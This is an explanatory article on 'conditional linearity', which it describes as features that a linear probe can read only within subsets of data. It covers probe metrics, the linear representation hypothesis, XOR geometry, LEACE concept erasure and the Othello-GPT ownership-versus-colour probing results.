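# Conditional linearity: when a neural network feature can be read by a linear probe only within subsets of the data

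## Linear probes and what they can show

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a neural network's internal activity to test whether a property of the input can be easily read from that activity. Sometimes a probe trained on all the data does no better than guessing, but when the data is split by a second property, separate probes read the first property well within each part. "Conditional linearity" is a descriptive label for this pattern, not an established term. Judging a claim about it requires knowing what a probe's score means and, especially, what a low score doesn't rule out.

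### Activations, features and directions

A neural network processes an input in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, one per neuron, called the layer's activation for that input. In a large language model, this list has thousands of entries and can be pictured as a point in a space with that many dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as whether a film review is favourable or whether a photograph contains a lion. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, define a feature as a function of the input alone, so a feature exists whether or not any network represents it.

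In a layer with only two neurons, three favourable reviews might produce the activations (3, 1), (2, 0) and (4, 2), and three unfavourable ones (1, 2), (0, 1) and (2, 4). Neither coordinate alone separates the groups, because a first coordinate of 2 and a second coordinate of 1 each appear in both. Subtracting the second coordinate from the first gives 2 for every favourable review and −1, −1 and −2 for the unfavourable ones. This subtraction is a linear probe with weights (1, −1) and a threshold of 0.

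A linear probe multiplies each coordinate of an activation by a weight, adds the products to get a score, and compares the score with a threshold. The weights form a vector that gives a direction in activation space, and the score measures how far the activation lies along that direction. In two dimensions, the points where the score equals the threshold form a straight line perpendicular to the direction, with the predicted positives on one side. In more dimensions, they form a flat surface.

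Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the name "probe" in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* and compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. Training a probe does not change the network. The fitting problem is also convex, meaning that training cannot get stuck in a false minimum, so a bad score is rarely due to bad luck in the fitting. On ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, their probes' error in naming the object in a photograph fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block of layers.

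The probe's weights are fitted to one part of the labelled data, the training set. The reported score should come from a separate part, the test set, not used to fit the weights. A probe with thousands of weights and few examples can fit even random labels, so its training score proves very little.

### Accuracy and AUC

Accuracy is the share of test inputs that the probe classifies correctly. It is easy to inflate. If 90% of the reviews are favourable, a probe that labels every review favourable is 90% accurate. Accuracy also depends on the classification threshold.

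AUC (area under the curve) avoids both problems because it depends only on how the scores rank the examples. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Suppose three favourable test reviews score 2.1, 0.9 and 0.4, and two unfavourable ones score 0.6 and −1.0. The favourable review scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. With the threshold at 0, accuracy is 80%. Raising the threshold to 1 lowers accuracy to 60% but doesn't change the AUC. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level. An AUC of 0 means that every positive scores below every negative, so the probe has found a great deal of information even though its ranking is reversed.

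### What a failed probe leaves open

A pooled probe is a single probe trained on all the data, without splitting it. An AUC near 0.5 for a pooled probe does not by itself show that the network lacks the feature at that layer. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, quotes early studies that drew roughly this inference.

The ResNet-50 figures show why a low probe score does not prove that information is absent. Each layer computes only from what the previous layer passes on, so the raw pixels must contain all the information about the photograph that later layers have. Yet a linear probe on the pixels was wrong 99% of the time, barely better than guessing among the dataset's thousand categories, because no weighted sum could extract the information in that form. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability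 research, lists "the probe scored low, so the property is not encoded" among the improper uses of probing.

One response is to try a more flexible probe, usually a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which is a small neural network with a hidden layer. It computes several weighted sums of the activation, replaces the negative ones with zero, and then takes weighted sums of the results. This lets it learn bent boundaries and interactions between coordinates. A well-known example involves a network trained on move sequences from the board game Othello, where probes were used to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) reports that linear probes did poorly and two-layer MLP probes had much lower error. On a randomised copy of the network, the same MLP probes still erred about a quarter of the time, almost no better than linear ones. The gain therefore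 depended on something the network had learned in training.

That control matters because a flexible probe can do part of the computation itself. Barez and colleagues distinguish between properties that can merely be computed from an activation and properties that the activation meaningfully encodes, and a powerful probe makes the two hard to tell apart. *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) points out that a probe with no restrictions can decode from an early layer anything it can decode from a later one, so its success doesn't show what the layers in between accomplished. Belinkov also describes experiments by Hewitt and Liang with control labels, which are random, so a probe can fit them only by memorising. Nonlinear probes tended to fit these labels well, and much better than linear probes did.

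Pimentel and colleagues, whom Belinkov also discusses, argue that anyone who wants the best estimate of how much information an activation holds should use the most complex probe available. That seems right for estimating the amount of information, but conditional linearity concerns whether the information is in a simple form.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Researchers rely heavily on linear probes partly because of the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that neural networks represent features as directions in activation space. A strong version holds that this is true of every feature a network uses, and a weak version that it is true of some. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) collects counterexamples to the strong version, such as language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version is hard to refute,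 perhaps too hard, because its defenders can always reply that a counterexample is not one of the features it covers.

Lee and colleagues therefore propose stating every such claim for a particular model, layer, feature and dataset. They define a feature as linearly represented if some choice of weights and threshold keeps the average error over that dataset below a stated tolerance. The dataset is the important part of this definition for conditional linearity, because a feature can be linearly represented over each half of a dataset but not over the whole.

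The word "linear" is also ambiguous, so Garg and colleagues split the hypothesis into two claims. Linear representation means that each feature i has a fixed vector aᵢ, and the activation is the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by its feature's value zᵢ. Linear accessibility means that each feature has a probe vector bᵢ whose dot product with the activation recovers zᵢ to within a small error.

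The vectors aᵢ and bᵢ can differ. Suppose "cat" adds (1, 0) to the activation and "happy" adds (1, 1). These vectors are not at right angles, so a probe along (1, 0) would respond to happy texts as well as to texts about cats. A probe with weights (1, −1) scores 1 on the cat vector and 0 on the happy vector, so it reads "cat" perfectly. A probe must be at right angles to the vectors of the other features.

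When a layer has more features than neurons, the feature directions cannot all be at right angles to each other, so each probe picks up some interference. Garg and colleagues ask how many neurons a layer needs to hold m features when at most k of them are active in any one input. If any decoding method is allowed, a number proportional to k·log(m/k) is enough, by classical results in signal processing. If the decoder must be linear, a number proportional to k²·log m is enough, and they prove that it cannot be much smaller. Doubling the number of active features therefore roughly quadruples the neurons needed with a linear decoder, but only roughly doubles them when any decoder is allowed. The lower bound for linear decoders still holds when each feature is either present or absent and the probe's output only has to fall on the correct side of a threshold, as in most probing experiments.

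So a linear probe could fail because of crowding alone, even if the network embeds every feature linearly. Crowding can also make subset probes look somewhat better than a pooled one, because an interfering feature that is held constant within a subset adds only a constant, which the probe's threshold absorbs. Conditional linearity in its clearest form has a different cause. The target feature has no fixed vector, because the direction in which it moves the activation depends on the value of another feature. Adding neurons would not by itself help.

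### Decodable, stored, used

Discussions of probes often conflate three questions: whether a probe can decode the feature from the activation, in what form the network stores the feature, and whether the network uses it to produce its output.

A probe's score on held-out data shows how well that kind of probe can decode a feature, but not the form in which the network encodes it. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) describes a probe for grammatical category that scores well, although the activation may encode only which word is present, from which the category follows. A good score also doesn't show that training produced the feature. Alain and Bengio found that the random, untrained layers of a digit classifier cut a probe's test error from 8% to 2%.

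It is harder to show that a network uses a feature, because this requires changing the activation and checking whether the output changes to match. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) did this in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, using small networks with two layers and one attention head each. They trained the networks on sequences of nested brackets, where the correct closing bracket depends on which bracket opened last. On the harder versions of the task, a probe's estimate of nesting depth had a correlation of 0.67 with the true depth, yet deleting the probe's direction did not reduce the network's accuracy. Cutting the attention link from a closing bracket to its partner lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 0.967, compared with 0.014 for cutting a random link. Further interventions suggested that the decoded directions do help to steer attention,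 so the deletion result does not establish that the network leaves them unused.

A larger model shows a similar gap. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and Sinha, 2026) examined a truthfulness probe on the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. Removing activation components that mattered to both the probe and the model flipped the model's output in up to 27% of cases, compared with 6% for equally large sets of components that mattered only to the probe. Training probes within subsets can provide evidence about whether a feature can be decoded and what form it takes, but even a high score cannot show that the model uses the feature.

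### Four clusters and a definition

The standard picture of conditional linearity uses four clusters of activations in the plane, centred on (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The target feature is present in the first two clusters and absent in the other two, so it is absent when exactly one coordinate is positive. This is the pattern of XOR, or "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two binary features is true.

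No straight line puts both positive clusters on one side and both negative clusters on the other. If the clusters are round and equal in size, every direction gives an AUC of exactly 0.5. Accuracy can still exceed 50%, because a line that cuts off the corner at (1, 1) classifies three of the four clusters correctly. Ordinary training methods usually won't find that line, because the positive and negative examples have the same average position.

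Call the two coordinates h₁ and h₂. Splitting the data by the sign of h₂ lets the same vertical line separate the target's presence from its absence perfectly in each half. The target is present on the right in the upper half and on the left in the lower half. An MLP probe with two hidden units can solve the whole problem without a split. It can add the positive part of h₁ + h₂ to the positive part of −h₁ − h₂, which gives 2 at the centres of the positive clusters and 0 at the centres of the negative ones. The MLP probe's success would show that the information is present, while the split also shows which second feature makes the target linear.

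The Othello network is an example of this. Lee and colleagues recount that linear probes for black against white reached only 62–75% accuracy, whereas Nanda and colleagues (2023) reached 99% by probing for "mine" against "yours", relative to the player about to move. A black disc is "mine" when black is to move and "yours" when white is. Colour is therefore an XOR-type combination of ownership and turn. Among positions where black is to move, a linear probe for ownership is also a linear probe for colour.

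Conditional linearity is defined for a particular network, layer, dataset, target feature and conditioning feature, which is the second property used to split the data. A subset probe is a linear probe trained and tested only on inputs that share one value of the conditioning feature. The target is conditionally linear, given the conditioning feature, when the subset probes read it well on held-out inputs and the pooled probe does not. In the terms of Lee and colleagues, each subset has its own weights and threshold that keep the error within tolerance, but no single choice of weights and threshold does so for the whole dataset. The experimenter decides what score counts as reading the target well, preferably before looking at the results.

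A probe that succeeds within a subset may not be reading the target feature. If the conditioning feature is constant in that subset, the XOR of the two features gives either the same labels as the target or exactly the opposite ones. *Compressed Computation* (2025) discusses a warning from Marks (2024) that a probe trained only where a second feature is 0 may have learned the XOR, in which case it will give the opposite of the target's value wherever that feature is 1. In the paper's toy network, linear probes could read both the target and the XOR, but reading the XOR took considerably larger weights, so a training method that penalises large weights would tend to favour the target. Testing each subset probe on the other subset (cross-subset transfer) can distinguish the two. In the four-cluster picture, a probe trained on the upper half scores an AUC near 0 on the lower half.

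## The geometry of a feature that is linear only within subsets

Two binary features sort the inputs into four groups. The average activation of each group largely determines how well a linear probe can do on the pooled data and within each subset. The four-cluster picture is one arrangement of these averages. A short formula covers every arrangement and distinguishes cases where a pooled probe must fail from cases where it only loses some accuracy.

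### Four means and what they determine

Let a be the target feature and b the conditioning feature, each equal to +1 when present and −1 when absent. The mean activation of the inputs with values a and b is

mean(a, b) = m + a·u + b·v + ab·w

The vector m is the average of the four group means, u is the shift associated with the target regardless of b, v is the shift associated with the conditioning feature, and w is the part of the target's shift that changes sign with b. The formula requires no assumptions about the network, because any four group means determine the four vectors. For example, w equals the sum of the two group means where a and b agree minus the sum of the two where they differ, all divided by four.

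Within a subset where b is fixed, subtracting the mean of the negatives from the mean of the positives cancels m and v and leaves 2(u + b·w), which is 2(u + w) when b = +1 and 2(u − w) when b = −1. In pooled data with four groups of equal size, averaging over b cancels every term that contains b, so the class means are m + u and m − u, which differ by 2u.

If u is zero and w is not, the pooled difference is zero, while the subset differences are 2w and −2w, which point in opposite directions. The four-cluster picture has this form, with u = (0, 0), v = (0, 1) and w = (1, 0).

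When the four groups differ in size, the pooled difference can depend on v and w as well as u. Let p be the average of b among the positives and q its average among the negatives. The pooled difference is then 2u + (p − q)·v + (p + q)·w. The v term appears when the two features are correlated, and it lets a pooled probe score above chance by reading b instead of a. The w term appears when one subset outweighs the other. If 70% of the positives and 70% of the negatives have b = +1, then p and q are both 0.4, and with u = 0 the pooled difference is 0.8w. A probe along that direction reads a correctly for the 70% of inputs with b = +1 and reverses it for the rest. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of removing sensitive attributes from image representations, derives an equivalent split using covariances. Equalising the four groups makes p and q zero and leaves only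 2u, so it should be done before testing whether u is zero.

w can be nonzero even if the network has no dedicated computation for the XOR. In the LessWrong discussion of *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, one commenter suggests that a language model computes each feature slightly differently when the other is present. An attention head, which moves information between positions in a text, may contribute to both features, and contribute less to one when it also carries the other. Any systematic difference of this kind contributes to w. Such interference would probably leave w small compared with u, so it is a better explanation of why probes can often read XORs than of why a pooled signal is missing.

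### An example on one axis

The effect can occur even in a layer with a single coordinate h. In one example, the target is present at h = −1 and h = +1 and absent at h = −2 and h = +2, all four values are equally common, and b is the sign of h. Both class means are 0, and the formula gives m = 0, u = 0, v = 1.5 and w = −0.5.

In the right half, a threshold at 1.5 separates the classes perfectly, with the positives below it. In the left half, a threshold at −1.5 does the same, with the positives above it.

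Logistic regression, the usual way to fit a linear probe, turns the score kh + c into a probability and chooses k and c to minimise the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. With k = c = 0, every input gets a probability of one half and the average loss is 0.693. Setting k = 1 lowers the loss on the positive at +1 to 0.313 but raises it on the positive at −1 to 1.313. The losses on the negatives become 0.127 and 2.127, and the average over all four points rises to 0.970. Any other nonzero slope also does worse than the flat probe, because the loss curve bends upwards and the decrease on one side never makes up for the increase on the other, so the best fit gives every input the same score.

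Yet a threshold at −1.5, with everything above it called positive, classifies −2, −1 and +1 correctly and gets only +2 wrong. No single threshold can beat this 75% accuracy, because the positives lie between the negatives. Logistic regression doesn't select this threshold because +2 is 3.5 units on the wrong side, and log loss increases with a mistake's distance from the threshold. The AUC of h itself is 0.5, since h is higher for the positive in two of the four positive-negative pairs.

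A different geometry can also produce 75% accuracy. Another commenter in the LessWrong discussion notes that computing the OR of two features is enough to get about 75% on their XOR. If a layer has a direction for the OR, the two XOR classes have different means along that direction, and logistic regression can use the difference.

### The theorem about equal means

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph et al., 2023) proved that linear predictors can do no better than a constant guess exactly when all classes have the same mean activation. The flat fit is an instance of this result.

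The theorem requires the activations to have a finite mean and every class to have a positive probability. It covers linear predictors, which multiply the activation by a matrix and add a constant, and losses that are nonnegative and convex in the prediction. If the class means are equal, no linear predictor has a lower expected loss over the whole distribution than the best constant guess, for any such loss. Conversely, if a constant guess is optimal under log loss alone, the class means must be equal. The class means are equal exactly when every coordinate of the activation has zero covariance with the label. These results hold for any cluster shape and any number of dimensions.

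A linear predictor cannot do better than a constant guess when all the class means are equal. Because the loss is convex, the average loss within a class is at least as large as the loss at that class's average prediction. Because the predictor is linear, that average prediction is the prediction at the class mean. If the class means are equal, this prediction is the same for every class, so the predictor's average loss is at least that of a constant guess. Conversely, if the class means differ, some small move of the weights away from zero lowers the log loss.

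The theorem does not cover accuracy, which counts every mistake equally, however far the score is from the threshold. The threshold at −1.5 can therefore reach 75% accuracy without contradicting the theorem. *LEACE* lists an equivalent condition, that every linear classifier shows "statistical parity", which the paper defines as equal average scores in each class. Decisions made by thresholding those scores can still differ between classes. Here h averages 0 in both classes, but the threshold at −1.5 classifies all of the positives and only half of the negatives as positive.

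The theorem does not cover AUC either, as He and colleagues warn. Suppose four positives score −3, 1, 1 and 1, and every negative scores 0. The two classes have the same mean score, but the positive scores higher in three out of four positive-negative pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. A logistic probe fitted to optimality, however, gives every input the same score, so its AUC on the data used to fit it is exactly 0.5.

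### Why linear erasure leaves a feature readable within subsets

Belrose and colleagues used the theorem to design an eraser called LEACE (least-squares concept erasure). It makes the class means equal while changing the activations as little as possible, and for a binary feature it removes at most one direction. In balanced data, it removes u. The eraser may alter w but does not eliminate it unless w is parallel to u, and the subset differences become exactly opposite. Erasure can therefore turn an ordinary linear feature with some interaction into a clear case of conditional linearity. In the one-axis example, u is already zero, so the eraser leaves the data unchanged.

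He et al. prove more generally that LEACE leaves a linear signal in at least one subset whenever the two subset signals are nonzero and not parallel, even if the features are independent. When the features are correlated, the constraint is tighter. If 2u + (p − q)·v + (p + q)·w = 0, p differs from q, and v is nonzero, then u or w must be nonzero, so an erased representation whose means still distinguish b must carry some signal about a within the subsets.

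The experiment used 19,237 chest radiographs, with the presence of a chest tube as the target and a diagnosis of pneumothorax (collapsed lung) as the conditioning feature. After erasure, a linear probe for the tube had an AUC of exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the eraser. In a follow-up analysis, the eraser was fitted on the same representations that the probe later read. A logistic probe that also received the diagnosis still reached AUCs of 0.564 and 0.530 within the two subsets. An eraser that equalised the means within each subset reduced these to 0.502 and 0.483.

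The remaining linear signal is small, but this experiment may understate it. The logistic probe used one set of weights for both subsets, with the diagnosis as an extra input, so it could shift its threshold between subsets but not reverse its direction. Separate probes for each subset might have scored higher, because the geometry after erasure makes it more likely that the feature has opposite directions in the two subsets.

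The theorem's guarantee also weakens on new data, where the class means are no longer exactly equal. For 85 pairs of attributes in face photographs, He and colleagues found that linear probes scored exactly 0.5 on the fitting data and between 0.538 and 0.554 on new photographs, depending on the image model. So a pooled score slightly above 0.5 on new data doesn't rule out equal class means in the fitting data. MLP probes scored between 0.863 and 0.903 on the same new photographs.

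Some erasers make the within-subset signal stronger. One method subtracts the pooled mean difference from each example according to its label. Part of that difference, (p − q)·v, comes from b, and subtracting it pushes positives and negatives apart inside each subset, even where no difference existed before. In the radiograph study, this method raised the within-subset AUC of an MLP probe by 0.066 to 0.142 compared with the original representations. EleutherAI's *Oracle LEACE* contains a similar warning that another eraser, which also needs each example's true label, can increase the information available to nonlinear probes while removing the linear part.

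### The difference must be large relative to the spread

A difference between means is useful to a probe only if it is large compared with the spread of the clusters. Suppose a probe's scores follow a normal distribution in each class, with the same standard deviation σ, and the class means are a distance d apart. The AUC is then Φ(d / (σ√2)), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. He et al. use this relation to predict how much erasure lowers the AUC.

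| d / σ | AUC |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.98 |

A pooled probe can fail even if u isn't exactly zero. Suppose the clusters are round with σ = 1, and u, v and w are at right angles to each other, with u of length 0.1 and w of length 1.5. The pooled means are then 0.2 apart, which gives the pooled probe an AUC of 0.56. The means within each subset are about 3 apart, which gives the subset probes an AUC of 0.98. If σ were 10 with the same means, the subset probes would reach only 0.58, too low to show conditional linearity.

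The spread also usually differs between directions, so the best probe direction often differs from the line between the means, tilting away from directions in which the activations vary a lot for other reasons. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) measured how much a single axis can miss. In the small language model Qwen2.5-1.5B, one axis found without training a classifier separated true from false statements with an AUC of 0.938, while a full linear probe on the same activations reached 0.989. The weights of two subset probes may also not be exact opposites even when u is zero, because they depend on the shape of the clusters in each subset as well as on the mean differences, which are opposite.

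### Four patterns that a split can reveal

**Shifted thresholds.** If w is zero, both subsets share the direction u, but the best threshold along u can change with b because the midpoint between the classes is m + b·v. For example, suppose the positives are at 1 and 11, the negatives are at 0 and 10, and b records whether the value is above 5. A probe can separate the classes perfectly within each subset, but a pooled probe reaches at most 75% accuracy and an AUC of 0.75. With more dimensions, a pooled probe can often avoid this by using a direction perpendicular to v. If it can't, adding b as an input fixes the problem, because the weight on b shifts the threshold.

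This pattern can technically meet the definition, since the subset probes succeed where the pooled probe does poorly. But it is better not to count it as conditional linearity, because the target still has one fixed direction. A pooled probe that also receives b is therefore a fairer comparison.

If u and w are both nonzero and not parallel, the subset directions u + w and u − w are rotated relative to each other. *Truth is Universal* (2024) describes true and false statements that separate along one direction when they are affirmative and along another when they contain a negation. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* uses the sum and the difference of two such directions, which correspond to u and w up to scale.

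A pooled probe can still work well when the feature's direction rotates between subsets. With round clusters, σ = 1, and perpendicular u and w that are both 1.5 long, the subset directions are at right angles, yet the pooled AUC is 0.98. The subset probes do only slightly better, at 0.999. Rotated directions count as conditional linearity only when u is small relative to the spread and w is not, and this condition has no natural cutoff.

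Conditional linearity is clearest when u is zero or close to zero. The subset directions are then opposite, so a probe trained on one subset ranks the other subset's examples in reverse order.

Even when a target is linear within each subset, the activation may not contain it. He et al. give the example of a representation that consists of a single bit, the XOR of the target and an independent feature b, each present half the time. The bit is statistically independent of the target, so no probe of any kcan read the target from it. Within each subset defined by b, however, the bit determines the target perfectly. In the formula, u and v are both zero, and the positives of one subset lie exactly where the negatives of the other do. In the one-axis example, v is 1.5, so b can be read from the activation. Before concluding that a layer contains a conditionally linear target, one should check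 that a probe can also read the conditioning feature from it.

Some features are defined only on a subset of the inputs. Dog breed, for example, has a value only for inputs about dogs. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2025) allows for this by defining a feature as a function on a subset of the inputs, and calls the feature active on that subset. A pooled probe for "terrier or poodle" has no correct labels for texts about bridges. Leaving those texts out makes the pooled data identical to the subset, and inventing labels for them makes the probe learn something else. Neither choice produces a pooled failure to compare with the probe's success on the subset, so this pattern doesn't count as conditional linearity either.

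### A ring, and the limits of splitting

Some nonlinear features can't be read by a linear probe even after the data is split by a second feature. Suppose the positives lie evenly on a circle of radius 1 and the negatives on a circle of radius 2 around the same centre. Distance from the centre separates the classes perfectly, and an MLP probe can learn it, but no linear predictor beats a constant guess because both class means are at the centre. Splitting the data by something unrelated to position, such as whether the text has an even number of words, leaves two complete rings with a common centre in each subset, so the subset probes fail exactly as the pooled probe did. Both u and w are zero, and the target affects only how the activations spread around their mean.

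Splitting this ring by position can make the feature linear within each subset if the cuts are fine enough. In the one-axis example, which is a slice along a line through the ring's centre, splitting by the sign of h was enough. On the full ring, splitting into left and right halves gives subset probes an AUC of about 0.79. Splitting into quadrants makes every subset perfectly separable, because a straight line fits between the inner and outer arcs within each quadrant. With enough cuts, almost any feature becomes linear in each piece. A claim of conditional linearity is therefore informative only if the conditioning feature has few values and is defined independently of the activations. The one-axis example would meet both conditions only if the sign of h matched some property of the input.

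Whether the ring is nonlinear depends on the layer's coordinates. If one neuron computed the squared distance from the centre, a linear probe could read that neuron. Kutluozen and Internò (2026) point out in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that any sufficiently rich set of coordinates, even a random one, makes a linear readout possible. A ring in one layer may therefore be linearly readable in the next even if the network has learned nothing specific about radius.

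Language models contain circles too, but they work differently from this ring. Engels and colleagues found them using sparse autoencoders, which break activations into sums of learned vectors, only a few of which are active at a time. In GPT-2-small and Mistral 7B, the activations for the days of the week and the months of the year lie in order around circles, and the position around the circle indicates the day or month. In GPT-2, the radius reflects a separate "intensity" direction, so the whole shape resembles a cone. On an ideal cone, a linear probe could read the radius from the height.

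The models also use these circles. Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", and Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly. The researchers then took the activation for the day or month word at one layer and changed its position on the circle to match another day or month. They replaced the rest of that activation with its average over all the prompts so that other components could not interfere. In the early layers, this changed the output almost as much as replacing the whole activation with the one from a prompt about the other day or month.

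A circle of this kind is multi-dimensional but not conditionally linear. The seven days sit at the corners of a heptagon, and a straight line can cut off any one corner, so a single pooled probe can recognise Monday. The paper reporting these circles describes them as linear in the sense that they lie in a low-dimensional flat subspace, and nonlinear only in the sense that one dimension isn't enough. A linear probe can't read some other labels on a circle. On a perfect circle of months, the odd-numbered and even-numbered months form two hexagons with the same centre, so no linear predictor confined to that plane can tell them apart. Splitting the year in half doesn't make them separable, because the labels still alternate along each arc.

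Engels and colleagues call a multi-dimensional feature reducible if some rotation and shift breaks it into parts that are statistically independent or parts that are never active together. Their example of parts that are never active together is breed of dog, since a dog is not both a terrier and a poodle. Real activations rarely meet the definition exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure degrees of reducibility and acknowledge that the resulting judgement may be subjective. The pair of coordinates in the four-cluster picture is reducible by this test, because h₁ and h₂ are independent when the clusters are equal. h₂ gives the conditioning feature, and h₁ gives the XOR-type combination of that feature with the target. The layer stores only one-dimensional, linear features there, and they do not include the target.

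## Choosing the feature to condition on

A feature that makes a target linear may not be obvious at first. In Othello-GPT, the board-game network, the same activations looked nonlinear under one set of labels and linear under another.

### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the same colour. The trapped discs change colour. For *Emergent World Representations*, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. It is an eight-layer transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and its activations have 512 coordinates. Its only input is the list of squares played so far, and its only task is to predict the next move.

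On new games, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorisation can't explain this, because a version trained without the games that began with one particular move, out of four possible opening moves, still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

When classifying each square as empty, black or white, the best linear probes were wrong on 20.4% of squares and the best MLP probes on 1.7%. To test whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues changed its activations in small steps until the MLP probe's output showed one disc flipped, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. The network averaged 0.12 errors per position, counting both illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed, compared with 2.68 without the edit. On boards that no legal game could reach, it averaged 0.06 errors with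 the edit and 2.59 without it. They concluded that the network represented the board and that this representation appeared to be essentially nonlinear.

The linear probes failed because of the choice of labels. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda noticed neurons that fired on every other move. One neuron in layer 5 responded on odd-numbered moves when square D1 was white and E2 was black, and on even-numbered moves when the colours were reversed. Black normally plays the odd-numbered moves, so in both cases D1 held the opponent's disc and E2 held a disc of the player about to move.

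Nanda then trained linear probes on only odd moves or only even moves, and they were nearly perfect. Each probe also worked reasonably well on the other half of the moves with its output reversed. The feature is conditionally linear, and its direction reverses between odd and even moves, as expected from the geometry when u is zero.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg avoided the split by probing for "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead. They compared probes at each layer of the same network.

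| Probe and labels | Accuracy, earliest activations tested | Accuracy, best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: black, white, empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
| MLP: black, white, empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Linear: mine, yours, empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

The 75% in the first row overstates how well the linear probe read disc colour. The game starts with four discs and each move adds one, so on average about 47% of squares are empty over a full game. A probe that identified every empty square but assigned disc colours at random would score about 73%, so the linear probe was barely better than chance at colour. The 79.6% accuracy of the original linear probes would correspond to about 62% on colour, far below what the MLP probes achieved.

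Nanda and colleagues also edited the board by adding the "mine", "yours" or "empty" vector to the activations. Flipping a disc this way left an average of 0.10 mistakes, versus 0.12 with the earlier method and 2.72 with no edit. Erasing a disc left 0.02, versus 0.11 with the earlier method. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also reports linear board representations that influence the network's moves, and finds that they generally become clearer in the later layers of deeper models.

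### Colour as a combination of ownership and turn

For an occupied square, let a be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let b be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. Let the ownership feature g be +1 when the disc belongs to the player to move and −1 otherwise. Then g = ab and a = gb. The product of two such features is +1 when they match and −1 when they differ, so it is XOR with the labels swapped. Splitting the data by the product or by XOR therefore gives the same two subsets.

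Suppose the network has a fixed vector s for ownership and another, r, for turn. The mean activation is

m + g·s + b·r = m + b·r + ab·s

This is the earlier formula for four group means, with u = 0, v = r and w = s.

The small pooled signal for colour may come from r. Each move adds a disc for the player who made it and flips at least one more, so the player about to move tends to have slightly fewer discs. Knowing whose turn it is therefore gives a weak clue to a disc's colour.

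The same substitution works for any target. Replacing a with gb in the general formula swaps u and w:

m + a·u + b·v + ab·w = m + g·w + b·v + gb·u

Whenever u is zero and w is not, the XOR of the target and the conditioning feature has one fixed direction. The clearest cases of conditional linearity therefore also have a linear description, at least for the group means. One can look for it by relabelling the data with the XOR and training a pooled probe. If u and w are both large, relabelling only replaces one mixture of u and w with another.

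The Othello account also requires the network to track whose turn it is. Counting moves isn't quite enough, because a player with no legal move must pass. Baldwin, in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT’s Emergent Representations*, trained a new copy of the network and found that linear probes could read the turn with over 99% accuracy. The network also uses this information, since adding the "black to play" direction in an early layer made the later layers compute a different board. In one example, nearly all the moves the network then predicted were right for black, with two errors.

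### Two descriptions of the same activations

These results could mean that Othello-GPT represents colour conditionally, with a direction that depends on the turn, or that it represents ownership and turn, and the MLP probe computes colour from them. Nanda suspected the second. He reports that Chris Olah, another interpretability researcher, had predicted it, while Martin Wattenberg, who co-wrote the original work, had expected a truly nonlinear representation.

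A probe on a single layer can't distinguish these readings, because they are the same equation written in different variables. Interventions don't necessarily distinguish them either. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes two circuits. The first checks whether inputs 1 and 2 match, checks whether inputs 3 and 4 match, and then checks whether those two results agree. The second computes the first check and the final answer directly from the inputs, without computing the check on inputs 3 and 4. But the first check and the final answer together determine the result of that missing check, so the states of the two circuits correspond one to one, and every intervention on one circuit has a counterpart in the other. Ownership and turn correspond to colour and turn in the same way.

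Geiger and colleagues argue that the best approach to such questions is to ask which description generalises and predicts. For Othello-GPT, this favours ownership. Nanda used the ownership probe to interpret the input weights of the layer 5 neuron and found that they matched the pattern "C0 is empty, D1 is theirs, E2 is mine", which makes C0 a legal move along that diagonal. Describing the neuron in terms of colour takes two patterns, one for each player. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads that attend only to the current player's earlier moves and others that attend only to the opponent's, which makes sense if the network uses ownership.

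The colour description isn't false, though, and anyone who needs a disc's colour can still read it by combining the two probes. Nanda and colleagues make a similar point with an imagined neuron that stores the squared distance between two objects. The neuron seems to represent distance nonlinearly, but Newton's law of gravity uses the squared distance, so it could just as well be a linear representation of the natural quantity. They suggest that what counts as natural may depend on the observer.

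### A split that makes any labels linear

Relabelling can also produce conditional linearity for any labels a, even random ones. Given any feature g that a linear probe can read, we can define the conditioning feature as b = ag. Then a equals g where b = +1 and −g where b = −1, so the probe for g reads a in the first subset and, with its output reversed, in the second.

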